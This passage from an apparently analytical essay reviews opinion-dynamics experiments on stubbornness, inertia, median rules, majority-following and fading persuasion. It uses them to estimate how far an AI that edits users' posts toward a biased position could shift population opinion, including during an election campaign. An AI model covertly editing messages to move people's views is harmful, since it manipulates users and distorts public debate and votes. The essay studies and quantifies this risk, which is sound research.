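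With no further fitting, the correlation between predicted and actual final opinions was 0.87. This is partly because final opinions resemble starting ones, so the correlation for changes of opinion, 0.81, is a better test. That is still impressive, but students assigned the points after the discussion. Someone who hadn't changed their opinion would naturally report having relied on their own judgement, so the weights may partly reflect the outcome they are supposed to predict.

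The table shows the amplification factor that this estimate implies for the test case. In other experiments, people's estimated susceptibility to influence was 0.3 to 0.5, which corresponds to a λ of 0.7 to 0.5.

| Basis of the estimate | λ | Amplification factor | Long-run shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Susceptibility of 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.42 | 0.008 |
| Average reported by the students | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.010 |
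| Susceptibility of 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.96 | 0.017 |
| Discussions that ended in a compromise | 0 | 25 | 0.450 |

Under the first three estimates, social influence would reduce the AI's bias instead of amplifying it. These estimates are also far above the stubbornness of 0.3 that Tsirtsis and colleagues assumed in their main simulation.

The last row comes from a result that fits the Friedkin-Johnsen rule badly. In 31% of the discussions, all four students ended on the same opinion, which none of them had started with. Under the rule, this can happen only if everyone's λ is zero, because any permanent attachment to a starting opinion would keep people at least slightly apart. Another 32% of discussions ended in agreement on one member's starting opinion, and 37% ended in disagreement. The correlation across all the discussions can therefore be high even though nobody appears to have been stubborn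 in many of them.

The researchers' regression also suggests that the reported weights overstate stubbornness. Rearranging it shows that people moved about 16% further than predicted and also drifted towards the middle of the scale. But some groups were under high pressure to reach consensus, so some students may have accepted a compromise without fully believing it.

The conversion to a factor of 0.55 needs a correction, because in this version of the rule people also give some of their remaining attention to their own current opinion, which no AI edits. If everyone's λ is 0.64, the factor falls to 0.20. The published figures imply that λ varied a lot among the students, with a standard deviation of about 0.3. If half of a large population had a λ of 0.34 and half had 0.94, the factor would be 0.39, because the half with the lower λ would move much more.

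Students who had influenced earlier discussions also became more stubborn, giving themselves more weight in later ones, and this effect grew over the session. By the tenth dilemma, a student whose influence had averaged 35% instead of the usual 25% would be expected to have a λ about 0.14 higher on the next one. Using a single λ for each person is therefore a simplification, even within one session.

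Most of these experiments use hypothetical problems, although the model has been applied more widely. *How truth wins in opinion dynamics along issue sequences* (Friedkin and Bullo, 2017) uses it to explain how groups come to accept or abandon the correct answer to a factual question. In later experiments, Friedkin and co-authors had groups appraise images of nine animals and two countries, Russia and North Korea. We can't infer λ for abortion or gun control from these studies. Few people changed their stance in Huq and colleagues' group discussions, which suggests that people were strongly attached to their initial opinions or that their opinions moved slowly.

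### Attachment to the start or slowness to move

A person can resist influence by repeatedly returning to their starting opinion, as in the Friedkin-Johnsen rule, or by moving slowly from their current opinion, which is usually called inertia. The two look the same at first, but with inertia, a person who has moved doesn't try to go back.

The table shows each kind of resistance applied to the test case, with a weight of 0.64 on the person's own opinion and the rest on messages from others.

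| Round | Average opinion if the weight is on the starting opinion | Average opinion if the weight is on the current opinion |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.450 | 0.450 |
| 1 | 0.456 | 0.456 |
| 2 | 0.459 | 0.463 |
| 5 | 0.460 | 0.481 |
| 10 | 0.460 | 0.511 |
| 50 | 0.460 | 0.682 |
| Long run | 0.460 | 0.900 |

Resistance to persuasion can be modelled as attachment to one's starting opinion or to one's current opinion. After one round the two give identical results, because everyone's current opinion during that round is still their starting opinion. An experiment that measures opinions once, shows people some messages and measures again therefore can't distinguish them. Yet attachment to the starting opinion limits the shift the AI causes to 0.01, while attachment to the current opinion only delays a shift of 0.45.

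*Rethinking the Micro-Foundation of Opinion Dynamics* (Mei, Bullo and colleagues, 2019) compared the update rules using data from an online guessing game. Groups of six people estimated the number of dots of a certain colour in an image, saw everyone's answers anonymously, and could revise twice. The researchers used data from 71 participants, who each answered 30 questions. They estimated each person's weights from the first 20 questions and used those weights to predict answers to the last 10.

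Some of the rules Mei and colleagues tested gave weight to a person's first answer (stubbornness), and others to the latest answer (inertia). The rules with inertia had notably low errors. This counts against relying on stubbornness to limit an AI's influence, but participants were guessing about dots, and people have little reason to be attached to such a guess. Mei and colleagues warn that the fitted weights weren't stable over time and don't describe lasting traits of the participants.

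*Learning hidden influences in large-scale dynamical social networks* (2020) explains people's attachment to their starting opinions as the continuing effect of outside factors that influenced the group in the past. Religion can be such a factor for political opinions. Someone whose view of abortion comes from their religion still has that religion after reading a hundred edited posts. On this interpretation, λ should be high for an opinion that rests on something lasting and low for one formed five minutes ago.

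### Averages and medians

Mei and colleagues mainly asked whether people follow the average of what they hear or the median, the middle answer. The simplest median rule predicted third-round guesses with a typical error 46% lower than that of the simplest averaging rule. Median rules also did better than averaging rules when the researchers added inertia or attachment to the first answer.

They argue that averaging gives distant opinions too much pull. If Ana is at 0.1, a message at 0.9 pulls her eight times as hard as an equally weighted message at 0.2. Under the median rule, it doesn't matter how far a message is from her opinion, only which side it is on. This is an advantage when people guess the number of dots in a picture, because one careless answer of 10,000 would ruin the average. On a scale from 0 to 1, no opinion can be that far out, so the median's advantage might be smaller.

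The choice between the median and averaging rules matters when an AI has few users. Suppose everyone in the test case hears everyone else and adopts the median opinion, without stubbornness. If the AI edits a tenth of messages, the median stays at 0.25, as it would without the AI. Under averaging, the same AI eventually brings everyone to 0.9. If the AI edits more than half of the messages, everyone ends at 0.9 under the median rule too. People who give at least half of their attention to their own opinion never move under the median rule, whatever the AI does.

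An experiment on group accuracy suggests a different problem with plain averaging. In *The Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds*, Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017) randomly assigned people to a decentralised network, a centralised network or a control group, and compared their answers before and after social influence. The tasks included estimating the calories in food (Northwestern University, *How does network structure influence the wisdom of crowds?*). Group estimates improved in the decentralised networks and got worse in the centralised ones.

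If everyone has equal influence and gives the same weight to their own answer, averaging can't change the group's mean, so it can't make it more accurate. Becker and colleagues attribute the improvement to people with better initial estimates revising less. People's stubbornness was therefore related to their initial estimates, whereas the formula for the amplification factor assumes that everyone is equally stubborn. In politics, the more stubborn side needn't be more accurate. In the averaging models, a difference in stubbornness between the sides can also move the average more than the AI does.

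Other experiments have had mixed results on whether influence makes groups more accurate. *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* describes some findings of better estimates and others of herding and systematic bias. Group discussion therefore does not always produce the improvement seen in Becker and colleagues' experiment.

### Following the majority or reasoning about it

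The binary models predict very different results depending on whether people copy one person or follow a majority. *Testing Models of Social Learning on Networks* (Chandrasekhar, Larreguy and Xandri, 2020) compares majority-following with Bayesian reasoning, in which people work out how much independent information each guess contains. It calls majority-following a DeGroot rule because people average their neighbours' yes-or-no guesses and choose the more common one.

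The experiment involved 665 villagers in the Indian state of Karnataka and 350 students at ITAM, a university in Mexico City. Groups of seven had to guess which of two bags the experimenters had chosen. One bag held five yellow balls and two blue ones, and the other held the reverse. Each person received one private clue that was right with probability 5/7, then saw the guesses of their network neighbours and guessed again, for six rounds on average. Participants earned money for correct guesses.

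The networks included clans, groups whose members have more links to one another than to outsiders. If majority-followers in a clan agree, they keep agreeing forever, even if they are wrong.

| | Indian villagers | Mexican students |
|---|---|---|
| Clans that stayed on a wrong guess when Bayesians would have changed it | 95% | 30% |
| People who changed their guess after they could have worked out what most of the clues said | 95% | 60% |
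| Estimated share of Bayesian reasoners | 10% | 50% |

The estimates are rough, with standard errors of 13 and 18 percentage points, and the figure for Mexican clans is based on only 33 cases. *A Comment on "Testing Models of Social Learning on Networks"*, by Agranov, Gillen and Persitz, corrects the original paper's result about when a Bayesian should imitate a neighbour, which requires a stronger condition than the paper stated. The correction affects another of that paper's tests but not the two in the table.

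In both countries, about 87% of second-round guesses matched the majority. This isn't strong evidence against copying, because with clues of this accuracy, someone who randomly copied one of three guesses, including their own, would match the majority about 80% of the time. A population in which two-thirds copied this way and the rest always followed the majority would also produce 87%.

The clans provide better evidence. Suppose the three members of a clan agree, and each also hears one outsider who disagrees. If each copied a guess at random, the chance that all three would keep their guess for one round would be 42%. In the Indian experiment, 95% of clans kept theirs until the end of the game. So the Indian villagers, at least, behaved much more like majority-followers than copiers.

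People therefore seem able to follow the kind of rule that can absorb a small AI bias. However, the same habit also kept wrong guesses in place. If an AI once pushed a clan past the tipping point, the clan would then hold on to the AI's position. The Mexican results also show that we can't assume one rule for everybody. The two samples may differ because of education, familiarity with such tasks or something else.

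People in the same experiment may follow different update rules. *A Comment on "Learning from Aggregated Opinion"* discusses three online experiments by Oktar, Lombrozo and Griffiths (2024) on how people respond to a summary of others' opinions. A Bayesian model predicted changes in opinion best overall, but simpler rules predicted them better for a substantial percentage of participants.

### Opinions far from one's own

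Some models go further than a confidence bound and have people move away from distant opinions. Takács, Flache and Mäs (2016) tested this idea in *Discrepancy and Disliking Do Not Induce Negative Opinion Shifts* and found that neither a large difference of opinion nor dislike of the other person made participants move away from that person's opinion.

In *Learning Opinion Dynamics From Social Traces*, Monti, De Francisci Morales and Bonchi (2020) fitted a model to political conversations on Reddit and also found little sign that people moved away from opposing views. Reddit users choose which conversations to join, so this is weaker evidence about cause and effect than an experiment would give, but it comes from the kind of setting in which people would use an "improve" button.

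The idea that people discount distant opinions has more support. *Quantifying machine influence over human forecasters* extends the DeGroot rule to people who see a machine's forecast, and finds that the forecast influences people less the further it is from their initial belief. The study cites earlier work that found the same for influence between people.

This favours the gradual version of bounded confidence, under which even a strong AI bias still influenced opinions in the test case. I therefore wouldn't count on people's resistance to distant opinions to block the influence of an AI that exaggerates.

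### Why many models fit the same data

Proskurnikov and Tempo observed in 2017 that researchers had proposed social models "in abundance" but rigorously analysed only a few, and had given even less attention to validating them experimentally. As the results above show, validation is difficult because attachment and inertia are identical after one round, and because a mixture of copiers and perfect majority-followers can look like majority-followers who make mistakes.

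Online data make the update rules harder to test. A platform records what people post, but not what they thought before they read their feed or which posts they paid attention to. If two friends' opinions become more similar, one may have influenced the other, or they may have read the same news. The modeller has to estimate people's opinions, influence weights and stubbornness together, and different combinations can fit the same posts.

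Matching an overall pattern is easier, but it is weaker evidence for a particular rule. Mei and colleagues simulated several models and found that only the median rule produced networks with extreme opinions at the edges, as in a large Twitter dataset. They randomised the other models' parameters, so one of those models might have done better with carefully chosen parameters.

Recent data don't measure the AI's pull precisely enough to predict the outcome in a population without stubbornness. Spiro estimated that Metaculus forecasters had moved 2.3% of the way towards AI forecasts, with an interval that included zero. If we treat that movement as the AI's pull in such a population, zero means no effect and 2.3% means that everyone ends at the neutral point. At a stubbornness of 0.64, the outcomes for these two values differ by less than 0.006 in the test case. The 2025 discussion data from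 Chuang and colleagues are better for fitting these rules because they include private opinions before and after each conversation. But there are only two private measurements per person, so it is hard to separate attachment from inertia with these data either.

A better test would measure private opinions after every round, stop the conversation, and measure them again weeks later. People with inertia should keep the opinions they held when the conversation stopped, and people attached to their starting opinions should drift back toward those.

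### How long a round lasts

A round has no fixed length, and researchers define it differently. In *Dynamical networks of influence in small group discussions*, a round is one person speaking while everyone else listens and revises their opinions. In the ball-guessing experiment, it is one guess by everybody. In the model of Friedkin and colleagues' groups, opinions typically took 13 to 16 rounds to settle, while the median discussion lasted 11 minutes. That suggests slightly less than a minute per round, but the number of rounds depends on an arbitrary definition of "settled".

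In the test case without stubbornness, opinions take 17 rounds to move halfway to the AI's neutral point. That would take about a quarter of an hour at the speed of those discussions. If a round lasts a week, it would take four months, during which people also forget what they read.

Estimates of how quickly persuasion fades vary widely. Gerber, Gimpel and colleagues (2011), in *How Large and Long-lasting Are the Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads?*, randomised the timing of advertisements in a campaign for state governor and found strong effects that soon disappeared. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, found that a conversation with a chatbot reduced belief in a conspiracy theory by about 20%, and that the effect had not faded after two months. An edited post from a friend seems more like the advertisements,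 because people read it quickly and don't argue with it.

We can add fading to the averaging models without a new equation. If people move a fraction d of the way back to their starting opinion between rounds, they follow the Friedkin-Johnsen rule with a stubbornness of d. The next table shows the long-run shift in the test case for people who are not otherwise stubborn. The half-life is the time it takes for half of a change of opinion to fade.

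| Half-life of a change | One round per hour | One round per day | One round per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| One day | 0.260 | 0.017 | 0.0001 |
| One week | 0.408 | 0.125 | 0.017 |
| Two months | 0.445 | 0.349 | 0.145 |

The size of the shift depends on how many rounds of discussion fit into one half-life. If a change in opinion has a half-life of a week, people who discuss an issue weekly shift by slightly less than the one-off bias of 0.018, and people who discuss it daily shift by seven times as much. An AI's influence could therefore build up during an election campaign, when people talk about the candidates every day, and affect the vote even if it mostly fades afterwards.

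News that moves everyone's opinion by the same amount makes the AI's effect harder to detect but hardly changes its size, because the populations with and without the AI move together. If news instead led people to form their opinions afresh every ten rounds, the shift caused by the AI in a population without stubbornness would never exceed 0.15, instead of growing to 0.45. With a stubbornness of 0.3, it would make almost no difference, because the shift is nearly complete within ten rounds. The last two results assume that people don't form their new opinions from AI-edited posts.
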